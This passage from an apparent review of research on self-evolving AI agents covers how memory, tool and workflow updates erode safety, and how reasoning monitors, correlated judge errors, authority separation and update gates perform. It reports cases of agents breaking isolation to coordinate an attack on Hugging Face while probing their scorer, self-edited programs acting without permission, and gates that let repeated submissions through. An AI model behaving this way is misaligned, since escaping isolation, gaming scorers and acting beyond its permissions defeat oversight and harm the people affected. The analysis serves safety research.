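Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. The original workflow refused 36.3% of these requests. If three attempts each refused at that rate, independently of one another, all three would refuse only

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Attempts by one model at the same request are rarely independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a workflow that asks several times and prefers any answer to a refusal will refuse less often, even if the model is no more willing to do harm. Adding a safety instruction to the selecting step helped only a little, and people had to find the step before they could add it.

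### Harmless memories and a fixed model

SE-Agent's notes made its prompt longer, and a longer prompt can change how a model behaves whatever the extra text contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect. The agents' weights stayed the same. In the main experiments, the agents gathered memories only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated home. At each step, an agent retrieved its three most relevant memories.

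The researchers first used Agent Workflow Memory, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with RSEA. In this experiment, it built up a memory in advance and then stopped updating it. The table gives attack success rates without and with that memory. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test agents with harmful requests on the web, and SafeAgentBench tests them with harmful requests in the home.

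| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
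| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. Some of the rises are small enough to be chance, but it is very unlikely that all 21 would rise by chance. Results were similar with ReasoningBank, a system that keeps adding to its memory as it works. Attack success rose early, and no model returned to its original level.

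To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories from ReasoningBank and filled the space with a more detailed version of the agent's ordinary instructions. On BrowserART, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 37% at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. Across five models and two benchmarks, the extra instructions changed the rate by no more than about three points in either direction. The memories raised it by up to 16 points, so their content accounts for most of the change.

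Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to do something, such as a general routine (opening a container and placing an object inside) or a step that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in others (lighting a flame). An agent that does only harmless tasks has no reason to refuse any of them, so its memory fills up with examples of complying. The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more memories at each step, although each memory was harmless by itself.

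In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its output correctly rather than making it less cautious. An attempt that had earlier failed for technical reasons now worked. This is just as dangerous for the people in the house, but it means the agent had seemed safe partly because it was incompetent.

If an agent becomes less safe by remembering tasks it went ahead with, adding memories of refusals might correct the problem. The researchers tested this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into an agent's experience. When its memory of those tasks included only the ones it had carried out, the attack success rate rose further. Adding refusals made the increase much smaller, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. The shop's agent could have the same problem if it remembered refusing to refund the year-old shoes but not why. It might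 then turn away someone with a cracked kettle.

### What SEABench found by searching for failures

A personal assistant is more likely to do harm in subtle ways, such as telling an employer something its user meant only for a doctor, than by writing malicious software. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures using an assistant that works for a fictional person and can read that person's emails, calendar, health records and finances.

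SEABench has 48 sequences of tasks. In each, the agent first does five ordinary tasks and may update itself in response to feedback. Depending on the sequence, it can change its standing instructions, how it handles memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off updating and give it five new tasks in which an earlier lesson may no longer apply. An agent that has never updated itself does the same tasks for comparison. Every test has a safe solution.

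With three models, this makes 720 tests. The evolving agents failed 316 of them (43.9%) on safety, and the comparison agents failed none. The evolving agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% against 35.7% for the comparison agents.

The failures often came from lessons that were too broad. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Others wrote rules with words such as "always", and these rules then took priority over earlier safety instructions.

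However, Das and colleagues designed their procedure to find failures, so 316 failures against none doesn't estimate how often updates cause harm. For each sequence, they started with 12 possible safety tests and kept five that the comparison agent had passed. A model then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolving agent would fail and the comparison agent would pass. The comparison agent's perfect record therefore reflects how the researchers chose the tests.

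A search like this can find differences between two agents that are exactly alike. Suppose both fail any given test 30% of the time at random. The chance that the first fails and the second passes is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. With six versions of the test, the chance of seeing this at least once is

$$1 - 0.79^6 \approx 76\%.$$

Das and colleagues guarded against this by counting a failure only if a judging model could trace it to an earlier update. That should remove many of the accidents, though the judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three models they tested.

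The record of every test version that the search tried is a better guide. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the comparison agents failed 833, or 24%. On 242 versions, only the comparison agent failed. This still suggests that updates made the agents less safe, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figures imply. We should not expect the same difference in everyday use, because the search favoured tests that the evolving agent might fail. Many of the attempts also reword the same task, so they are weaker evidence than 3,435 separate tests would be.

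Agents that updated their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for those that updated their instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. The search worked the same way for all three, so this is some evidence that bad lessons are more dangerous in tools. The only loss of ability also followed tool updates. Kimi K2.5's task completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points because the changes made its tools less useful outside the tasks it had learned from.

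### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may be able to spot a bad lesson before it does harm. Das and colleagues compared 480 pieces of reasoning by Kimi K2.5 from evolving agents and comparison agents. The evolving agents kept a claim without evidence in 69.6% of cases, compared with 43.3% for the others. They overrode a safety limit in 39.2% of cases, compared with 20.8%.

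The researchers used these differences to build a monitor. Statistical classifiers first flag suspicious reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol then checks whether the risk is still active and likely to lead to a failure. On 192 pieces of reasoning set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and raised false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

The monitor worked well when the bad lesson was in the agent's instructions or memory, catching about 90% of harmful outputs in each case. For tools and skills, it caught only 54.8%. An agent may sensibly decide to send a summary using its summary tool, and the tool may then include a bank account number. The agent's reasoning doesn't reveal the flaw because the flaw is in the tool's code. A monitor for tools would also have to inspect what they produce.

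False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where two in five outputs were harmful. Suppose only 10 of the shop agent's next 1,000 responses are harmful. A monitor with the same error rates would catch about seven of them and raise about 96 false alarms, so a manager would have to check roughly 100 alerts to find seven real problems. That may be worth doing for large refunds, but most staff would soon stop reading the alerts for small ones.

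The method also needs access to the model's reasoning, which not every company provides. Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of this analysis because its maker encrypts the full reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna gives only short summaries of its reasoning.

### Must a closed society of agents lose its safety?

These experiments show that agents can become less safe. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of agents that keeps evolving in complete isolation from human correction cannot remain as safe as it was at the start. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another.

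The argument treats safety as a matter of how often agents produce each possible output. Let $\pi^*(z)$ be how often an ideally safe system would produce the output $z$, and $P_t(z)$ how often it appears in the material that the agents learn from in round $t$. The distance from safety is

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

which is large when the agents rarely produce things that the ideal system often would. In each round, the agents generate outputs, filter them by their own standards and retrain on $N$ of those that pass.

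The first step uses the data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela applied to messages between agents. If nothing new comes in from outside, each generation can carry no more information about human standards than the one before. The second step explains how the agents might lose some of it. If a kind of safe behaviour $A$ has probability $P_t(A)$, the chance that it never appears among the $N$ outputs is

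$$(1 - P_t(A))^N.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 outputs, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 outputs will contain no examples of it. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour becomes rarer when neither it nor anything similar appears in the training data. After enough rounds, the agents may have forgotten it.

Safety could plausibly decline this way, but the argument doesn't prove that it must. The inequality in the first step means that information cannot increase, but it could stay the same. For example, an isolated society could keep a frozen copy of its original safety checker and filter every output through it. Wang and colleagues' model excludes this because every agent in it retrains in every round, so the proof doesn't cover the fixed core that other researchers recommend. The second step relies on an assumption about how models forget, which Wang and colleagues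 do not derive.

Wang and colleagues' measure of safety, $D$, is also questionable. If agents gave the same polite refusal to every harmful request, $D$ would grow because they would lose the variety of the ideal system, but nobody would be in more danger. The formal result is also weaker than the subtitle's claim that safety is "always vanishing". Wang and colleagues conclude only that isolated evolution "typically" leads towards lower safety once some safe behaviours have already become very rare.

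The examples from Moltbook add little, since they don't compare the same agents before and after a period of evolution. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined in. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shared hallucination, but it could just as well be play. In another, which they classify as collusion, an agent published a password for a paid service and others advised replacing it. It is also doubtful that the site was isolated, since the paper attributes one of the most extreme posts to a user and the reply to an agent. Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems with the model Qwen3-8B and report that safety declined there as well.

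The first step of the argument depends on the agent getting no outside correction. When people review updates, set held-out tests or supply new examples of safe behaviour, information about human standards enters the system again, and the argument no longer predicts a decline. The 1,000 pairs of responses that repaired much of the damage to Absolute-Zero are a small example. However, the argument doesn't show that an agent will stay safe if people check its updates.

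Whether outside feedback keeps an agent safe depends largely on what the feedback measures. The shop's star ratings come from people, but they carry almost no information about whether the shop owed anyone a refund. SEABench's agents likewise received feedback on whether they had completed their learning tasks, but not on whether they had acted safely. An agent in this position gets plenty of correction but is still nearly isolated with respect to safety.

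### Which updates, and compared with what

The evidence is strongest for memory. All three groups found a decline in safety using different systems, and Zhao and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the main cause. The declines for weights are consistent, but most of the models are small. The result for workflows comes from one system running one model. Only SEABench compares agents that changed their tools with agents that did not, and only on selected tests. Newer models are also affected, although GPT-5.6 Luna failed about half as many of SEABench's tests (30.0%) as Kimi K2.5.

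In most of these experiments, the agents got better at their tasks as they became less safe. SE-Agent's notes and AFlow's new workflow would have passed a test that measured only performance. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on each update before it takes effect, but neither they nor the other groups tried this.

These studies compare a self-updating agent with one that does not update itself, or with the same agent at an earlier stage. None compares a monolithic agent with a divided one. The results support the critics' claim that self-editing agents need an outside safety check, but they don't show that a separate reviewer would provide it. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, every memory came from a harmless task, so a reviewer who checked each memory for harmful content would probably have approved it.

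## Do separated parts check one another?

A second reviewer with the same habits as the first would probably have approved those harmless memories too. Another check adds less protection the more often it fails on the same cases as the first.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad updates. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same update 1% of the time. If they always miss the same updates, both fail 10% of the time and the second checker adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation $r$ between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they fall on exactly the same cases. If each checker misses a share $p$,

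$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, both miss 5.5% of bad updates.

The second checker matters only for the bad updates that the first one missed. If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 55% of those updates, compared with 10% if the errors were unrelated. A team that tested the second checker on a random sample of bad updates would measure a 10% miss rate and think its system was much safer than it was.

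### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another. In the first set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. In the second, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

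When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between models acting as judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $r$, a standard formula says that they provide about as much information as

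$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent judges.

| Panel | What it judged | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | Which of two replies is better | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which of two replies is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |

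The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine models used as judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, where fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

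The other two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.) The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

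Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as wrong, so the judges appear to fail together. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of cases, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their measured error rate would be 7.7%, and their errors would seem to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed their figure for the open-weight judges. However, those judges were wrong on more than a third of cases, and a few wrong labels affect the results much less for such judges than for judges that are nearly always right.

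The errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, which suggests pairing a strong judge with a weaker but different one. At average error rates of 8% and 34%, a strong judge and a weak one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of cases, compared with about 4.8% for two strong judges. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the strong pair. If a person has to settle each disagreement, this small gain in safety requires more than five times as many human reviews.

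It is hard to predict which models will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how well two models' answers compress together, since texts with the same patterns compress well. Across 38 models, even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The relationship is weak. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers did not distinguish pairs that often failed together from pairs that did so less often.

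A panel can still be useful if its members flag objections instead of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An update gate could stop whenever any reviewer objects and ask a person to decide. This would catch more bad lessons than a majority vote, but it would also stop more good ones.

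### Separate evidence may matter more than a separate model

A reviewer can use a different model from the agent, and it can also read different information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested the two differences together. Its gate lets a proposal through only if it passes two checks. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that got through.

| | Both checks read the same data | The second check reads an independent source |
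|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The share of unsafe proposals approved fell by about 11 percentage points with a different model and by about 41 with a different data source. Changing the source helped most when the shared data was out of date. Two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read the same stale data, but only 7.3% when one read a fresh source. When every source was faulty, 41.4% still passed.

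This experiment comes closer than the studies of judges to testing whether a second party stops harm, because it counts unsafe proposals. But it planted faults in the data, so it was bound to favour a fix that changes the data. A better data source may help less if the fault lies in a model's reasoning. The experiment also tested proposed actions, not lessons that an agent might save.

The shop should give the reviewer its own access to delivery dates, refund totals and the refund policy. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. A reviewing model that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with, so it can judge whether the code is consistent but not whether it does what people wanted. Likewise, the reviewer needs to read the refund policy to see what is wrong with the shop's refund lesson.

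Using a different model may still be worthwhile where it costs little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the defects found in two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. These figures only compare which defects the reviewers reported, and don't measure how strongly their errors correlate.

### Adding an agent can copy power or divide it

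Even an independent reviewer makes no difference if the agent can act without it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For each outcome that matters, such as reading a file of passwords, it finds the smallest group of participants, human or agent, that could bring it about.

For example, a bank clerk who can send payments alone has full authority over them. If the bank hires a second clerk with the same access, it copies that authority without adding a check, because either clerk can now send a bad payment. If it instead requires a manager to approve each payment, it divides the authority and adds a check, because neither the clerk nor the manager can send a payment alone.

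*AuthorityLens* applies this method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It uses a list of 599 outcomes, covering files, networks, passwords, databases and other resources. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Possible for one participant alone | Average participants needed |
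|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval (a person reviews) | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Approve for me (a model reviews) | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.69 |
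| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.67 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 1.95 |

The names of the settings are a poor guide to what they do. Full Access in Codex adds only two outcomes, but it removes the reviewer from 279 others. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the agent its command line, so the agent can reach all the same outcomes as in Build. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the command line and with it most of what the agent can do.

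Helper agents often get the same authority as the main agent. When Codex starts another agent, the new one gets the same permissions as the first. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but it can bring about every outcome that the main agent can. Gemini CLI limits some helpers more strictly. One can only read, and another can bring about none of the 599 outcomes. The three parts of the shop's refund agent would also have the same authority, because they run under one account.

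A reviewer can also have more power than it needs. In Codex's "Approve for me" setting, the reviewing model could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself. Someone who compromised the reviewer could therefore take actions as well as approve them.

*AuthorityLens* measures which outcomes are possible, but not how likely or harmful they are. If the researchers missed a route to an outcome, the configurations may provide less separation than the table suggests. The researchers also count every reviewer as a full participant, no matter how carefully it reviews or how closely it resembles the agent. The Gemini setting that needs 2.84 participants on average could therefore provide far fewer independent judgments, especially if the person involved approves almost everything.

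The list of outcomes is for coding agents in general, but a designer could write one for self-editing. For the shop, the list might include saving a lesson, changing the reviewer's instructions and raising the refund limit. If the refund agent can do any of these alone, adding more agents will not fix the problem unless that action requires at least one of them.

### Seven governments and a single agent

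A reviewer whose approval is required can also stop useful work. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* using SocialSystemArena, which models teams of agents on seven historical forms of government. They share the critics' doubts about monolithic designs and ask how best to organise a team instead.

Three of the teams, based on the Qin and Han dynasties of China, the Soviet Union and the Mongol Empire, work as chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. Two have gates, where an agent can reject the work. The team based on Tang China has one gate, and the team based on the US federal system has five. In the team based on Edo Japan, four agents work in parallel and another combines their results. In the Athenian team, seven agents vote on a proposal.

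Each team ran on three models. The two benchmarks are PinchBench, which has 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and handling files, and ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Structure | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | PinchBench: Kimi K2.5 | PinchBench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | ClaweBench: Kimi K2.5 | ClaweBench: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
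|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han (chain) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet (chain) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol (chain) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang (one gate) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US federal (five gates) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
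| Edo (parallel) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens (vote) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

The teams beat the single agent in 25 of the 42 comparisons. Fei and colleagues emphasise that the best structure changes with the model and the benchmark. The Tang team, for example, came first with MiniMax on PinchBench and last with Gemini. Only the Qin-Han team beat the single agent in every comparison. That team has no gate, but a separate agent watches its work and can issue warnings or force a decision.

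The comparison with the single agent is uneven because the single agent answered in one step, while the teams usually took two to seven. With MiniMax on PinchBench, the single agent used about 9,000 tokens per task and the teams used 45,000 to 123,000. With Gemini, the single agent used 241,000, about as many as several of the teams, and it beat five of the seven teams. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from extra computation. Each score also comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

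Fei and colleagues use "gate density" for the share of a structure's stages that are gates. The Tang team has one gate in six stages (0.17), and the US team has five in nine (0.56). Fei and colleagues suggest that gate density helps predict how much a structure will cost to run.

The most striking failure came from the structure with fewer gates, the Tang team, whose gate sends rejected plans back for revision. With Kimi on PinchBench, the gate rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. Fei and colleagues call this a gate-loop failure. With MiniMax, the same team needed about six steps per task. The US team avoided loops because a rejection ended the task, but this left many tasks unfinished. Because only two gated structures were compared, the results are better evidence about what should happen after a rejection than about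 gate density.

SocialSystemArena mainly measures whether teams complete their tasks. It has no harmful updates for a gate to catch, so a gate that could stop every dangerous plan would score no higher for it. The Tang gate was also a model that followed instructions, whereas Jing's design, which borrows from the same Chinese institution, uses a rule-based gate.

A feature that improves a gate's task score could make the gate useless for safety. The software behind SocialSystemArena includes an optional feature that forces approval after a set number of rejections. This ends a loop, but in an update gate it would let an agent get any lesson approved by submitting it often enough. A safer rule would end the attempt and leave the agent unchanged.

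Fei and colleagues hope that future teams of agents will choose their own structure based on feedback about their performance. But in these tests, the gated structures beat the single agent in only 5 of 12 comparisons, while the other structures did so in 20 of 30. A system that chose its structure by task score alone would therefore tend to remove its own reviewers. The choice of structure also needs a separate measure of safety, and the agents should not control that choice.

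### Where extra safeguards helped, and what they cost

Adding procedures to a single agent can also help or get in the way. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) put about 5,200 characters of working rules at the start of an agent's prompt and tested the agent on administrative tasks in healthcare. The rules included checking results and leaving certain decisions to people. The study did not test separate roles.

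On requests for an insurer to approve a treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 6 of 25 tasks without the rules and 10 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each improved from 3 to 8, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 either way. On other kinds of task, the rules sometimes hurt performance. For example, Gemini's average score on the insurer's side of the process fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

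One smaller model, Qwen3.6, did better with a much shorter instruction. It completed two of 20 tasks without the rules, one with them, and four when the rules were replaced by a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suggest that long procedures compete with the task for a model's limited capacity. The samples are too small to settle this, but if they are right, it would be a reason to give checking to a separate component with its own prompt.

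Two smaller findings bear on how to design reviewers. On the insurer's decisions, neither longer reasoning nor a debate among several agents corrected any of the wrong judgments. On a different set of tasks, a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back. One model always overruled the tool, and another always followed it. Telling the agent it could disagree changed nothing. The original rules had also pushed the agent to finish every case. When the researchers rewrote them so that refusing, waiting or asking for help each counted as a complete result, the agent got the case that had been hardest to fix right. A reviewer may also need instructions that count a refusal as finished work.

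*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) compares safeguards modelled on living cells with simpler ones. The main tests are simulations without language models. In one, a system that protected its most important operations when resources ran low completed all of them during bursts of demand, while a plain spending counter completed 39.8%. The two did equally well in three of the five patterns of demand. Another layer, meant to save resources earlier, did not protect any additional important operations and reduced the total work completed in one pattern by 1.7 points.

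Another test used groups in which some agents had been compromised. Each agent emitted a suspicion signal, and the signals added up and faded over time, like those some bacteria use to detect how many others are nearby. With 40% of the agents compromised, this method detected the problem 71% to 87% of the time and raised no false alarms. A majority vote detected it at most about 5% of the time, because the healthy agents outvoted the rest. Letting any single agent raise the alarm caught nearly everything but gave false alarms at 5% to 18% of the moments when nothing was wrong.

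The simulation makes two generous assumptions. First, the agents' random errors are independent, so adding up their signals cancels much of the noise. This would work less well if every agent ran on the same model. Second, the compromised agents produce the strongest signals themselves, though Banu acknowledges that a real one might hide.

Banu also ran tests with a real model, Gemma 4 27B. In all three runs, a program that compared the agent's stored settings with a saved copy found and repaired every change planted for the test, while versions without the program found none. On a code review task, other safeguards added 1,319 tokens and 27 seconds to a result that was already perfect without them. Comparing settings with a saved copy is the most useful of these safeguards for a self-evolving agent, but because such an agent changes its settings on purpose, the program would need a record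 of approved updates, kept in the fixed core.

### What 1,200 agents did together

An incident in July 2026 shows that having many agents may do little by itself to restrain them. OpenAI was testing agents' computer security abilities when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

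METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents in Ganesan's Infinity Machine also looked for weaknesses in their scorers, but on a far smaller scale.

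About 500 agents did not join, and the attack went ahead anyway. An agent that stays out removes one attacker, but it stops the others only if it can block them or alert someone who can. In the terms of *AuthorityLens*, these agents were copies of authority, because the attack did not need everyone's consent. The message board also let them influence one another, so agents that would have made different mistakes alone could have ended up making the same one. Designers should not assume that a crowd of agents will contain enough sensible ones to restrain the rest.

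The incident provides much less evidence about designs that enforce separation. It did not include a reviewer with the sole power to approve an action and permissions that the other agents could not change. Nobody ran the same test with such a reviewer, or with a single agent, for comparison. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skills, which makes an attack more likely than in ordinary work. The isolation between them did fail, so a boundary needs testing before anyone depends on it.

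Agents that share what they learn would also be harder for an enforced gate to stop. In Jing's tests, 7.7% of disguised attacks got past the complete system. If 30 different attempts each had that chance of success independently, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time. A single agent might give up before finding an attack that works, but hundreds could divide the search and share any successful method. We don't yet know how well such a gate would hold against a group.

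## Can a failed update be stopped and undone?

Some bad updates will get past any gate, and dealing with one afterwards takes four separate tasks. Suppose the shop's agent has saved the rule that every unhappy customer gets a refund. The shop has to notice that refunds are going wrong, then stop the agent from using the rule, even if nobody has written a better one yet. It also has to write the better rule and find whatever else the bad rule affected, such as a later instruction to skip checking delivery dates. A system can manage one task and fail at the next. It may detect a bad update but keep running it, or delete a bad rule but keep everything the agent built on it.

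### A saved permission that went out of date

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that perform protected actions, such as writing to a file or returning private data. Each program starts out correct. In each generation, a model writes two new versions, usually to cut running costs, and the system chooses which version runs next. A separate record of the programs' actions shows whether they acted without permission. The programs must also complete the work they are allowed to do, so they can't succeed by refusing everything.

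In the main example, the original program checks with a permission service before every action. This is reliable but resource-intensive. In one set of experiments, each check used 12 units of resources and each action used one. A model therefore writes a version that checks once and saves the answer. Before each later action, the new version looks up the version number of the user's access token (a digital pass), which uses one unit, and checks with the service again only if the number has changed. Ten actions then use 31 units instead of 130. The shortcut passes every test because, under the existing rules, the token's version number changes whenever the user loses permission.

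The service then lets one user delegate permission to another. If the first user loses permission, the second does too, but the second user's version number stays the same.

| Event | Second user's version number | Is the action allowed? | Original program | Program with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | Yes | Asks, then acts | Asks, saves the answer, then acts |
| Second request | 1 | Yes | Asks, then acts | Sees the same number and acts |
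| First user loses permission | 1 | No | | |
| Third request | 1 | No | Asks, then refuses | Sees the same number and acts |

The program's code is the same before and after the change, but its test results, which were correct when the system recorded them, are now out of date.

### Old scores can keep a failed version running

Zhang and colleagues made changes of this kind in 72 histories, each following the descendants of one original program. The new rules made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe, even though they had been fully tested beforehand. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All 72 original programs still worked.

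The systems received new tests along with the new rules. When a system tested its current program against two proposed replacements, the unsafe programs were gone by the next generation, but they survived when a system chose from an archive of earlier versions using their stored scores. Zhang and colleagues varied what an archive-based system rechecked.

| Rechecked under the new rules | Unsafe at the end, original tests (of 72) | Unsafe at the end, independent tests (of 72) | Generations that ran an unsafe program (of 432) |
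|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 23 | 132 |
| Only the version being edited | 22 | 23 | 132 |
| Only the version that runs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rechecking only the version being edited made new edits start from safe code, but the unsafe program kept running because it still had the best stored score. In 123 of the 132 unsafe generations, a newly written program that passed the current tests was already available. Rechecking the version that runs solved the problem on the original tests, even when the model was editing unsafe code.

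The researchers found the same pattern in 48 histories that used parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both of which keep an archive. Selection by old scores kept the same unsafe programs running up to the hundredth edit in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the current tests. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the system switched to the thirteenth-edit program immediately, before any model had written new code.

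In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues copied the 48 archives after 20 edits, then continued one copy of each to 60 edits with old scores and another with updated scores. With old scores, 22 of the 48 programs chosen at the end were unsafe, 19 did nothing unauthorised but failed at some permitted work, and seven were fully correct. With updated scores, all 48 were fully correct.

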